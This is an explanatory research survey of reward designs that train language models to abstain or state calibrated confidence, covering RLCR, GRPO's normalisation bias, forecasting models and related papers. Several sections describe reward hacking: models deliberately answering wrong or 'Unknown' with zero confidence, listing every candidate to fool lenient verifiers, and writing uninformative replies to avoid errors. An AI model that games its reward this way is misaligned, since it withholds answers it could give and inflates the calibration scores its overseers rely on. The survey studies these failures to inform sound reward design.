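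*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a side effect of adjusting the abstention reward under GRPO. The paper sets this reward to 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempts in the group that were correct, so that abstaining earns more on harder questions. The threshold stays at 0.5, but a higher reward for abstaining raises the group's mean and so lowers the advantage of correct answers. In a group with 2 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 4 abstentions, the advantage of a correct answer falls from 2.12 to 1.54. The change therefore weakens the reinforcement of correct answers on hard questions, where they are scarce.

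Pan and colleagues instead compute the advantages with the usual rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and then add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, which leaves the other advantages unchanged. Their measure of how well the model chose when to abstain improved on 17 of 31 test sets, and average accuracy was almost the same. They trained each model only once, so improvement on barely more than half of the test sets is weak evidence that the method helps.

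### Paying as much for abstaining as for being right

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai et al., 2025) goes further and gives an abstention the same reward as a correct answer. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward is 0 if a verifying model finds any contradiction between the response and documents retrieved from the web, and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives 1.

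This is the case t = 1, where an answer earns p on average and an abstention earns 1. A policy that maximized only this reward would therefore abstain whenever p was below 1. Listing cannot earn more than abstaining, even under a containment check, because a list earns its coverage, which is at most 1. The full list of years only ties with "I don't know".

According to Chen and colleagues, a second term in the training objective keeps the model from always abstaining. This term subtracts β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The original model seldom abstains, so abstaining on every question would be a large change. The smallest change that avoids errors is to keep the correct answers and replace the wrong ones with "I don't know".

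The results roughly follow that pattern. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on prompts from real conversations and tested it on PopQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions). Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Among the PopQA questions it attempted, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it had not lost knowledge.

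The KL term is probably only part of the explanation. At the optimum of the stated objective, the odds of answering rather than abstaining would be the original odds multiplied by exp(−(1 − p)/β). Chen and colleagues used β = 0.001 for this model. Even if the original model answered 99 times for every abstention, the optimal policy would answer more often than it abstained only when p was above 99.5%. The trained model still answered PopQA questions on which it was wrong 60% of the time, so training must have ended far from that optimum. Chen and colleagues stopped training early if performance on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which is probably a large part of the reason.

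They found that with a weak KL term, the policy can also avoid errors by writing very short, uninformative responses. This happened in one comparison with β = 0.001, and the policy's score on a test of general helpfulness fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

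## One answer with a stated probability, scored by the Brier rule

Credit for abstaining reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below one threshold. Damani and colleagues ask for the confidence itself. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), trains a model to write one answer and a probability q that this answer is right. The reward is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared error of q:

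reward = correct − (q − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore scores 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q², and a wrong answer scores −q². A model gains or loses a full point if it states q = 1, and scores zero either way if it states q = 0.

### Why the honest probability and the likeliest answer earn most

Let p be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

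p(2q − q²) + (1 − p)(−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q. It is zero when q = p and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the model should state the true chance. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right. On the bridge question, with a single-answer check, the expected rewards are as follows.

| Response | Expected reward |
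|---|---|
| 1931, with probability 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1931, with probability 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 1931, with probability 1 | 0 |
| 1932, with probability 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 1934, with probability 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Any year, with probability 0 | 0 |

The second half of the argument depends on the weight given to correctness. If a right answer earned λ instead of 1 before the Brier penalty was subtracted, an honest model's expected reward would be p² − (1 − λ)p, which rises with p over the whole range only when λ is at least 1. RLCR sets λ to 1, the smallest weight that works. Damani and colleagues prove that some finite weight is enough for any bounded proper scoring rule, whereas no weight is enough for the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

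RLCR is also closely related to the threshold rule from Kalai and colleagues. Suppose that abstaining earns t, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model states its probability q of being right, and t is then drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If q is above t, the answer is scored; otherwise the model abstains. Averaged over all values of t, a right answer earns q + (1 − q²)/2 and a wrong one earns (1 − q²)/2. Both equal half the RLCR reward plus a half, so RLCR favours the same behaviour as training on all thresholds at once.

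A model trained this way should always give an answer instead of "I don't know", because even "1934, with probability 0.2" has a positive expected reward. The reader can then decide whether 0.2 is high enough.

### What RLCR did to accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO, using 32 responses per question. The model had to write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and finally a number for its confidence. One set of runs used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model could answer some questions but only guess at others.

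For comparison, they trained a second policy on correctness alone and estimated its confidence in several ways. The simplest was to ask the policy for a number after its answer. They also averaged the probabilities it had assigned to the words of its answer, and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether the policy's answers were right.

The table shows results on HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs present, and averages over six datasets not used in training, which cover trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

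| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Unfamiliar data, accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, asked for confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same policy, answer probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Same policy, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
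| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Much of the fall in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 could come from learning only the policy's average accuracy. The policy trained on correctness gave a probability near 1 almost every time, and a policy that is right 63% of the time and always gives 1 has a calibration error of exactly 0.37. If the RLCR policy had given 0.62 on every question, its calibration error would have been about zero and its Brier score about 0.235. Its actual Brier score was lower, at 0.21, so it did learn to distinguish questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, but only moderately well, as the AUROC of 0.69 also indicates.

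On unfamiliar data, RLCR had the lowest average calibration error, but at 0.21 it is still high. Results on a single dataset can be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, for example, every method is right about 90% of the time, so the policy that always claims near-certainty happens to look well calibrated.

The second set of runs used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Accuracy was similar with RLCR (72.7%) and the correctness reward (72.9%), but RLCR lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier matched RLCR on calibration error and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), but it requires training and running a second model. On unfamiliar data, calibration error was 0.25 for RLCR and 0.33 for the classifier.

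Damani and colleagues also tried briefly fine-tuning the model on written analyses of uncertainty before the mathematics training. This improved calibration (0.08 on mathematics, 0.18 elsewhere), but accuracy on unfamiliar data fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

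Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained policy to write the same analysis of its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The RLCR policy without the analysis had an error of 0.09 and wrote less than half as much. A policy trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, then asked for probabilities, had a calibration error of 0.31, as one would expect from a reward that depends on a single threshold.

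Damani and colleagues also tested how the policy divided its confidence among rival answers. They sampled several responses to the same question and added up the policy's confidence in each distinct answer. If the answers exclude one another, the total should not exceed 1. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA and exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than for the policy trained for correctness.

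### A list can be perfectly calibrated

The proof does not define what counts as a single answer. In the formula, p is the probability that the verifier accepts the response, whatever the response contains. If the verifier only checks whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the response, p is the list's coverage, meaning the probability that the list includes the correct answer. A model that reports this probability honestly has an expected reward of p².

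| Response | Honest q, containment check | Expected reward, containment check | Expected reward, single-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1931 or 1932 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1931, 1932 or 1934 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column assumes the model predicts that the check will reject a list and so states q = 0. If it stated q = 0.8 for the pair, it would lose 0.64.

With the containment check, the full list earns four times as much as "1931" under RLCR, compared with twice as much under the plain correctness reward. The stated probabilities are accurate in every row, including the full list's probability of 1, because that list is certain to contain the right year. A vague answer such as "the early 1930s, with probability 1" would also earn the maximum if the grader accepted it.

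The usual measurements would miss this problem if the evaluation used the same check as training. A policy that listed every possible answer and claimed certainty would score 100% accuracy, a Brier score of 0 and a calibration error of 0. The scoring rule rewards the policy for stating its true confidence, but someone still has to define what counts as one answer and build a verifier that enforces that definition.

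RLCR's Brier term does not change the verifier error rate at which listing earns more reward than a single answer. If the verifier accepts a fraction r of correct single answers and a fraction e of lists that contain the correct answer, the honest probabilities are r × p for a single answer and e × coverage for a list. The expected rewards are the squares of these probabilities, and squaring does not change which is larger.

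The same calculation shows that q estimates the probability that the judge will accept the answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is correct. If "1931" has a 50% chance of being right and a strict grading program recognises only half of the correct answers, the model gets its best expected score by stating 0.25.

The HotpotQA runs graded answers by exact string matching, so a list would have failed. The mathematics runs used only numerical answers because Damani and colleagues had found that verifier errors could make training unstable. Both choices are reasonable, but the good results come from graders that left little room for listing, so they are weak evidence of how RLCR would behave with a lenient one.

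### How GRPO can turn honest probabilities into extreme ones

A proper scoring rule guarantees honest stated probabilities only if training maximizes the expected reward. Standard GRPO does not, because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains the forecasts 0.6 and 0.8. Both are equally far from the true probability, so training should favour neither. If the event happens, the Brier penalties are 0.16 and 0.04, so the higher forecast scores 0.06 better than the group's mean. If it does not happen, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.64, so the higher forecast scores 0.14 worse than the mean. Weighted by 70% and 30%, these differences cancel exactly.

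After division by the standard deviation, the 0.06 and the 0.14 both become 1. The higher forecast now has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so the update reinforces it. The same would happen with forecasts of 0.8 and 1. The higher forecast scores better 70% of the time, and the rescaling removes the extra penalty for its larger losses in the other 30%, so the forecasts drift to 1. If the event's probability is below 0.5, they drift to 0.

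Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this pattern in experiments reported in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They first simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed rate of "yes" outcomes, and trained a minimal model that only chose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. With standard GRPO, the model predicted 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation reduced the calibration error from 0.24 to 0.002. PPO, which does not use this division, also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

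They then trained Qwen3-4B on laboratory results to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy hardly differed (67% and 68%), because a forecast on the right side of 0.5 counts as correct however extreme it is.

Both experiments used a logarithmic reward. For the Brier score, Bereket and Leskovec only calculated the advantages, which showed the same bias. The bias also requires that all the responses in a group share one outcome. This is always true of forecasts of a single event, and it is true of RLCR when all the responses give the same answer, since they are then all right or all wrong. The effect is less clear when a group contains several different answers. Damani and colleagues avoided the question by removing the division.

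### Forecasts, where the probability is the answer

They took that change from *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model read recent headlines and gave the probability of "yes". Its reward was minus the squared difference between that probability and the outcome.

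In this task the model has no candidate answers to list, because the question fixes the event and one probability covers both outcomes. The reward also needs no separate term for correctness, because the model cannot swap the event for an easier one. An honest forecaster who gives the event probability p has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), and can improve on that only by finding information that moves p closer to 0 or 1.

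Standard GRPO again led to extreme forecasts, with 39.3% of predictions in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model gave a probability of 0.000, which is far too confident for something merely unlikely. Without the division, the share of extreme predictions was 7.9%, but some responses switched to Chinese or turned into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text when they trained on a larger set with 100,000 generated questions.

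The table compares forecasts on 1,265 later questions. Always saying 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing. A model trained with it made better forecasts than o1, a much larger model and one of the strongest at the time, but the betting market's forecasts were still much better than either model's.

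Later projects have kept this reward and given the model more ways to find information. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a search agent to forecast events that have not happened yet and updates it as the outcomes arrive. The agent's forecasts improved over eight days of training. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the agent also searches for evidence, but it cannot see market prices during training, so it cannot simply copy them.

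A forecasting model that has to name the outcome could again list several candidates. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The model gives one name and a probability, and is scored with the RLCR reward. During training, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, checks whether the name matches the correct answer.

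A lenient judge does the most harm when p is low, and on such questions even the best guess may have a low p. Chandak and colleagues checked their graders by hand and found them right at least 95% of the time. That figure covers all kinds of responses, so it does not show how often the judge would accept a long list of names.

Chandak and colleagues also added an extra point for a correct answer, because the RLCR score alone discouraged the model from exploring on hard questions. The extra point may help because, at a stated probability q, the RLCR reward for a right answer is only 2q higher than for a wrong one. If the model honestly states 0.05, the difference is 0.1, compared with 1 under the ordinary correctness reward. The extra point raises it to 1.1. The model still maximizes its expected reward by giving its most likely answer and honestly stating its probability p, which earns p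 + p² on average. Under a containment check, listing all the candidates still earns more, with an expected reward of 2 compared with 0.75 for "1931" alone.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

RLCR's optimum does not sacrifice accuracy, but a policy may lose some before reaching it. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the loss was less than one percentage point on the kind of question used in training. On unfamiliar data, the policy trained on mathematics scored 50.9% with RLCR and 52.5% with the correctness reward. Others have found larger losses.

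Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics separately with each reward. On the 2024 AIME, RLCR scored 32.8% and the correctness reward 40.0%. The gap is about two of the exam's 30 problems, although the researchers sampled repeated answers to steady the estimate. RLCR scored 1.6 to 3 points higher on three easier test sets. Over all five sets, RLCR averaged 56.5%, while the model trained with the correctness reward averaged 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. RLCR scored 1 to 5 points lower on all three sets of programming problems. The losses on the AIME fit the idea that a low q weakens the incentive to find the right answer, but this would not explain them if RLCR kept GRPO's division, which cancels a uniform change in scale.

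Ma and colleagues offer a different explanation, a conflict between gradients. They prove that if a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, the direction that improves accuracy opposes the one that improves calibration. Intuitively, training on correctness makes confident responses more common, which raises the average confidence of a model that is already too confident.

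The proof's calibration gradient assumes fixed accuracy, and the conflict seems to come from that assumption. If training shifts one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to right ones, accuracy rises by one point. Average confidence rises by at most one point, and by much less if right and wrong answers carry similar confidence. The amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy therefore shrinks or stays the same. Better accuracy can thus improve an overconfident model's calibration, so the theorem is weak evidence that the trade-off is unavoidable.

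Their experiments with DCPO are more persuasive. DCPO gives the reasoning and the answer an advantage based on correctness, and gives the confidence a separate advantage. In ordinary GRPO, a correct solution with a badly chosen probability can get a low advantage for all of its text, including the sound reasoning. Separate advantages prevent this. With them, the policy averaged 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128. Without them, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the error rose to 0.258.

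Damani and colleagues gained less from separating the confidence reward from the correctness reward. They took a policy already trained on correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but calibration error was 0.08 and AUROC was 0.53, both worse than with RLCR. The results may differ from DCPO's because DCPO trains the reasoning and the confidence together from the start.

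DCPO also does not guarantee honesty. It penalises the absolute difference between q and a target, which mixes the correctness of the response with the share of correct responses in its group. Suppose a policy solves a problem 70% of the time and cannot tell which attempts succeed. With an equal mix, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The expected squared error would be smallest at q = 0.7, but the expected absolute difference is smallest at q = 0.85. The separation does not discourage listing either, because the answer still receives the ordinary correctness reward, which equals the coverage under a containment check.

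### Confidence values that the model never tries

A policy can learn to output a confidence of 0.3 only if it already does so sometimes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 5% of responses sampled from three open models stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. They prove that the update to each confidence value is proportional to how often the policy already produces it. If a policy outputs 0.3 once in 1,000 responses, about 97% of groups of 32 responses will not contain it.

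Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its calibration error but did not improve AUROC. The policy moved between a few confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In Damani and colleagues' own run with Qwen3-8B, the calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.23 after training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a small model's confidence stuck near 10 out of 100, probably because it had treated 10 as the top of the scale.

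As a remedy, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace each response's stated confidence with the average of the share of the 50 that were correct and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. They then train on equal numbers of responses for each confidence value, so that the model starts reinforcement learning already using the whole scale. The model learns to state its confidence from all of these responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. Across 16 test sets, this improved calibration and AUROC for five reinforcement-learning methods, including RLCR, with similar accuracy.

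### A second confidence, for the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to reduce the loss of accuracy by asking for two probabilities, one that the answer is right and one that the reasoning is sound. Let a be the first and s the second. The reward is the RLCR reward for a, minus a further penalty:

- λ₁(a − s)² if the answer is right
- λ₂s² if the answer is wrong

The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when the model assigns low confidence to the reasoning behind it. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

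They trained three models on mathematics and tested them on other mathematics problems and six unfamiliar sets of questions. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then calibration error.

| Model and test | Correctness reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9 / 0.40 | 54.8 / 0.22 | 56.5 / 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unfamiliar | 47.6 / 0.50 | 46.0 / 0.20 | 47.3 / 0.16 |
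| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6 / 0.32 | 66.0 / 0.16 | 66.1 / 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar | 47.2 / 0.48 | 51.0 / 0.22 | 51.6 / 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5 / 0.35 | 52.1 / 0.29 | 56.7 / 0.25 |
| Llama-8B, unfamiliar | 40.5 / 0.53 | 42.1 / 0.28 | 43.3 / 0.19 |

RLCR lowered the Llama model's mathematics score by more than seven points, so the loss is not always as small as Damani and colleagues found. RL-ARC recovered more than half of that loss and had a lower calibration error than RLCR in every row of the table.

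Part of the improvement may come from a reward for understating confidence. If both penalties have the same weight λ, the best s is p × a, and the best a works out as

a = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

With λ = 1, a model that believes "1931" has a 50% chance of being right should state 0.4. Giving the most likely answer still earns the highest expected reward, but stating the honest probability no longer does. Trained models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so lowering their stated probabilities improves calibration there even if they have not become better at judging their answers. A uniform reduction would not change AUROC, which was the same for RLCR and RL-ARC on unfamiliar data for two of the three models.

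That cannot be the full explanation, because the formula predicts no understatement when only one of the penalties applies. Lee and Lee tested each penalty alone on Qwen2.5-7B. With only the penalty for wrong answers, calibration error on unfamiliar data was 0.15, slightly lower than with both. A model could avoid that penalty without losing any reward by always stating s = 0 and leaving a unchanged. Perhaps the model does not choose the two numbers separately, so learning to lower one makes it lower the other too.

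## Confidence rewards that make a deliberate wrong answer profitable

RLCR subtracts a Brier penalty from a correctness reward of 1, the smallest correctness reward that works with this penalty. If the penalty is weighted more heavily than the correctness reward, an unsure model can earn more by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin, Motani and Lee (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They work out which rewards allow it and train models with both those that do and those that don't.

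### How a wrong answer comes out ahead

Tan and colleagues describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence c. A right answer earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), so if an answer has probability p of being right,

expected reward = p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c)

In RLCR, f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². Doubling the Brier penalty changes these to 1 − 2(1 − c)² and −2c². A model that honestly states c = p then has an expected reward of

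p − 2p(1 − p)² − 2(1 − p)p² = 2p² − p

This is negative whenever p is between 0 and 0.5, while a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns exactly 0. On the bridge question, "1932, with probability 0.3" has an expected reward of −0.12, so "1066, with probability 0" earns more. The honest answer "1931, with probability 0.5" has an expected reward of 0, the same as the deliberate wrong answer.

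The logarithmic score is worse. It replaces the squared error with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome, so f(c) = 1 + ln c and g(c) = ln(1 − c). If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p below about 0.648. Even "1931" earns −0.19 on average, which is less than "1066" earns.

Without a correctness reward, a model with any doubt about a question can expect a higher reward for giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence, because this earns a perfect confidence score.

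The model doesn't have to invent a date like 1066. If the grader marks "Unknown" as wrong, "Unknown, with probability 0" earns the same.

### Three conditions and a test at zero confidence

Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a confidence reward:

- Interpretability: a right answer earns more as the stated confidence rises, and a wrong answer earns less.
- Proper scoring: whatever p is, stating c = p gives the highest expected reward.
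- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest model rises with p.

A reward that meets all three conditions is called non-hackable, or safe. Weak versions of the conditions allow ties. The plain correctness reward is only weakly safe because it ignores the stated confidence. The first condition, interpretability, is redundant because any reward that satisfies proper scoring also satisfies it.

Their main theorem says that a reward is weakly safe exactly when there is a function h with

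f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c), h(c) ≤ 0 for every c, and f(0) ≥ g(0)

Here f′ and g′ are the rates at which the two rewards change with c, and f(0) and g(0) are their limits as c approaches zero. If h is negative everywhere, the reward is strictly safe.

The first two parts guarantee honesty. As the model raises its stated confidence c, its expected reward changes at the rate (c − p) × h(c). When h is negative, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and then falls, so it is highest at c = p.

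The last part ensures that a model can't gain by deliberately answering wrong. An honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, this gap is smallest at zero confidence. A designer therefore only has to check that, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

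Under RLCR, a deliberate wrong answer gains nothing over a right one when the model states zero confidence, because both earn 0. If the penalty is doubled, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one still earns 0. Under the logarithmic score, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as the stated confidence c approaches zero, however small the weight on the logarithm. This is why Damani and colleagues could fix any bounded scoring rule with a large enough correctness reward, but not the logarithmic one.

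The theorem also implies that a model's best policy on each question is either to make a full effort or to hack the reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. The model can reach a chance of being right, p, between these extremes by sometimes writing gibberish. But the gap between f and g widens with p, so the honest expected reward is convex in p and is always highest at one end of the available range.

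### What the models learned

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with algorithms related to GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation. They trained all three on HotpotQA-Modified, which omits some of the evidence, much as Damani and colleagues did. Easy questions keep both texts needed for the answer, medium ones keep one, and hard ones keep neither. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent on easy, medium and hard questions.

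| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 66.6 / 43.4 / 21.3 | 63.5 / 38.9 / 16.9 |
| Brier score only | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 0.4 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Logarithmic score only | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Correctness, doubled Brier penalty | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 64.9 / 32.2 / 13.8 | 60.8 / 21.9 / 6.7 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 62.8 / 26.3 / 10.5 | 66.5 / 41.5 / 18.1 |
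| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic score | 62.7 / 42.0 / 20.9 | 66.1 / 42.8 / 20.9 | 68.0 / 43.6 / 20.2 |
| RLCR | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 66.4 / 39.8 / 18.9 | 64.5 / 40.1 / 21.0 |

The scoring rules on their own reduced accuracy almost to zero. With the doubled Brier penalty, accuracy fell mostly on questions the models were likely to get wrong, as the calculation predicts. Qwen2.5-3B gave about 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than it did with the correctness reward. Accuracy with RLCR was never more than four points below accuracy with the correctness reward.

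Responses from the last training step with the doubled penalty show how the model did it. On one question, all eight responses named the same company with a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. On another, all eight said "Unknown" or something similar with a confidence of 0. On a third, six gave up and two guessed "Hog" with confidences of 60 and 70. The researchers picked these examples by hand but consider them representative.

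Gemma is an exception. Its accuracy was higher with the logarithmic score than with the correctness reward, even though the logarithmic score should encourage giving up more than the doubled Brier penalty does. With the logarithmic score, giving up earns more reward than trying to answer for any p up to 0.648, instead of 0.5. Before training, Gemma gave up on 42% of the hard questions, so it had plenty of such responses to reinforce, but after training with the logarithmic score it gave up on only 9%. The run lasted only 60 steps, and Gemma may have learned to answer before it learned that giving up earned more reward.

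The Qwen3 model also gave up less often than it should have. With the doubled penalty, it attempted 47% of the hard questions and got about 29% of those right, but it needed 50% to break even.

Results on mathematics varied with the dataset and the model. On DeepMath, a set of difficult problems, Qwen2.5-3B fell to almost zero accuracy with either hackable mixture, compared with 42% for the correctness reward. On BigMath, its accuracy fell by less than one point with the doubled penalty and by four points with the logarithmic score. The difference may be that BigMath has more questions the model finds easy. When trained on correctness alone, the model solved 95% of the easiest third of BigMath but only 53% of the easiest third of DeepMath, so on DeepMath it would rarely have been confident enough for an honest attempt to earn more than a deliberate wrong answer. Qwen3-4B, a stronger model,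 reached 69% and 79% on DeepMath with the same two mixtures and showed no sign of hacking.

These comparisons rest on few runs. On HotpotQA-Modified, the researchers replaced three Qwen2.5-3B runs, including RLCR's, in which the stated confidence had stuck near 10 out of 100. Training also collapsed on two Llama models with every reward, so the results cover only the Qwen and Gemma models.

### Giving up makes calibration look better

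Someone watching only overall accuracy could miss the hacking. Training with the logarithmic score raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified from 31.5% to 33.3%. All of the gain came from easy questions, while accuracy on medium and hard ones fell slightly. The correctness reward raised overall accuracy to 43.7%.

Models that behave this way score better on the usual calibration measures. The same Qwen3 model did better than RLCR on Brier score (0.14 against 0.21), calibration error (0.09 against 0.15) and AUROC (0.88 against 0.78). A response of "Unknown, with probability 0" perfectly predicts its own failure, so each one improves the averages. In the extreme case, Qwen2.5-3B trained on the Brier score alone had a calibration error of 0.005 and almost no right answers.

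Accuracy minus the Brier score, which is the average RLCR reward, is harder to game because a model that can answer a question gains nothing by failing on purpose. It is 0.191 for the logarithmic reward and 0.206 for RLCR.

Whether the behaviour is harmful depends on what the designer wanted. Many of the hard questions can't be answered from the texts supplied, and a user might prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right. But the doubled penalty sets an abstention threshold of 0.5 that the designer may not have intended, and the model withholds answers it could have given with an accurate, low probability. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with full confidence or guess with almost none.

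### Clipping the logarithmic score

A designer can limit the logarithmic score by clipping the stated confidence to keep it away from 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues suggest a range from 1/203 to 202/203 for a logarithm weighted by about 0.19. Their runs with that weight showed no hacking.

Those runs are not a test of clipping, though. In all the experiments, the model stated a whole number from 0 to 100, and the software converted it to a value between 1/202 and 201/202. The full-weight logarithmic score therefore had nearly the same bounds, and both Qwen models still learned to give up, so it was the smaller weight that protected the other runs.

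The test at zero confidence shows how the two choices interact. If the logarithm has weight k, a right answer at the lowest permitted confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one when

lowest confidence ≥ 1/(1 + e^(1/k))

This is about 1/200 for k = 0.19 and 0.27 for k = 1. With k = 1, clipping alone would work only if the reward treated every confidence below 27% as 27%. The reward would then not train the model to distinguish a 5% chance from a 25% chance.

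*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) uses a clipped logarithmic score to train a model to state its confidence in an answer it has already written. If this score were also used to train the answer, it would favour answers the model is sure are wrong over answers it is unsure about, because there is no separate reward for correctness. But the method treats the question and answer as given, so the model chooses only which confidence to state and cannot pick a wrong answer to make its forecast easier. For the same reason, the reward does not train the model to find better answers.

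### Safe rewards as averages over abstention thresholds

The threshold rule from Kalai and colleagues gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Suppose a designer applies it at every threshold t between 0 and 1, with a weight w(t) on each, and counts the answer only at thresholds below the stated confidence c. The total reward is then

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer

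g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong answer

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the first integral is 2c − c², which equals 1 − (1 − c)². In the second integral, the factor 1 − t cancels, leaving −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c². These are RLCR's rewards for a correct and a wrong answer. The weight falls as t rises because it has to offset the steeper penalties at high thresholds. The version of the rule that gives a reward of t for abstaining has no such penalties, so equal weights are enough.

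With equal weights, the penalty version becomes f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. It is strictly safe but penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence scores −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR.

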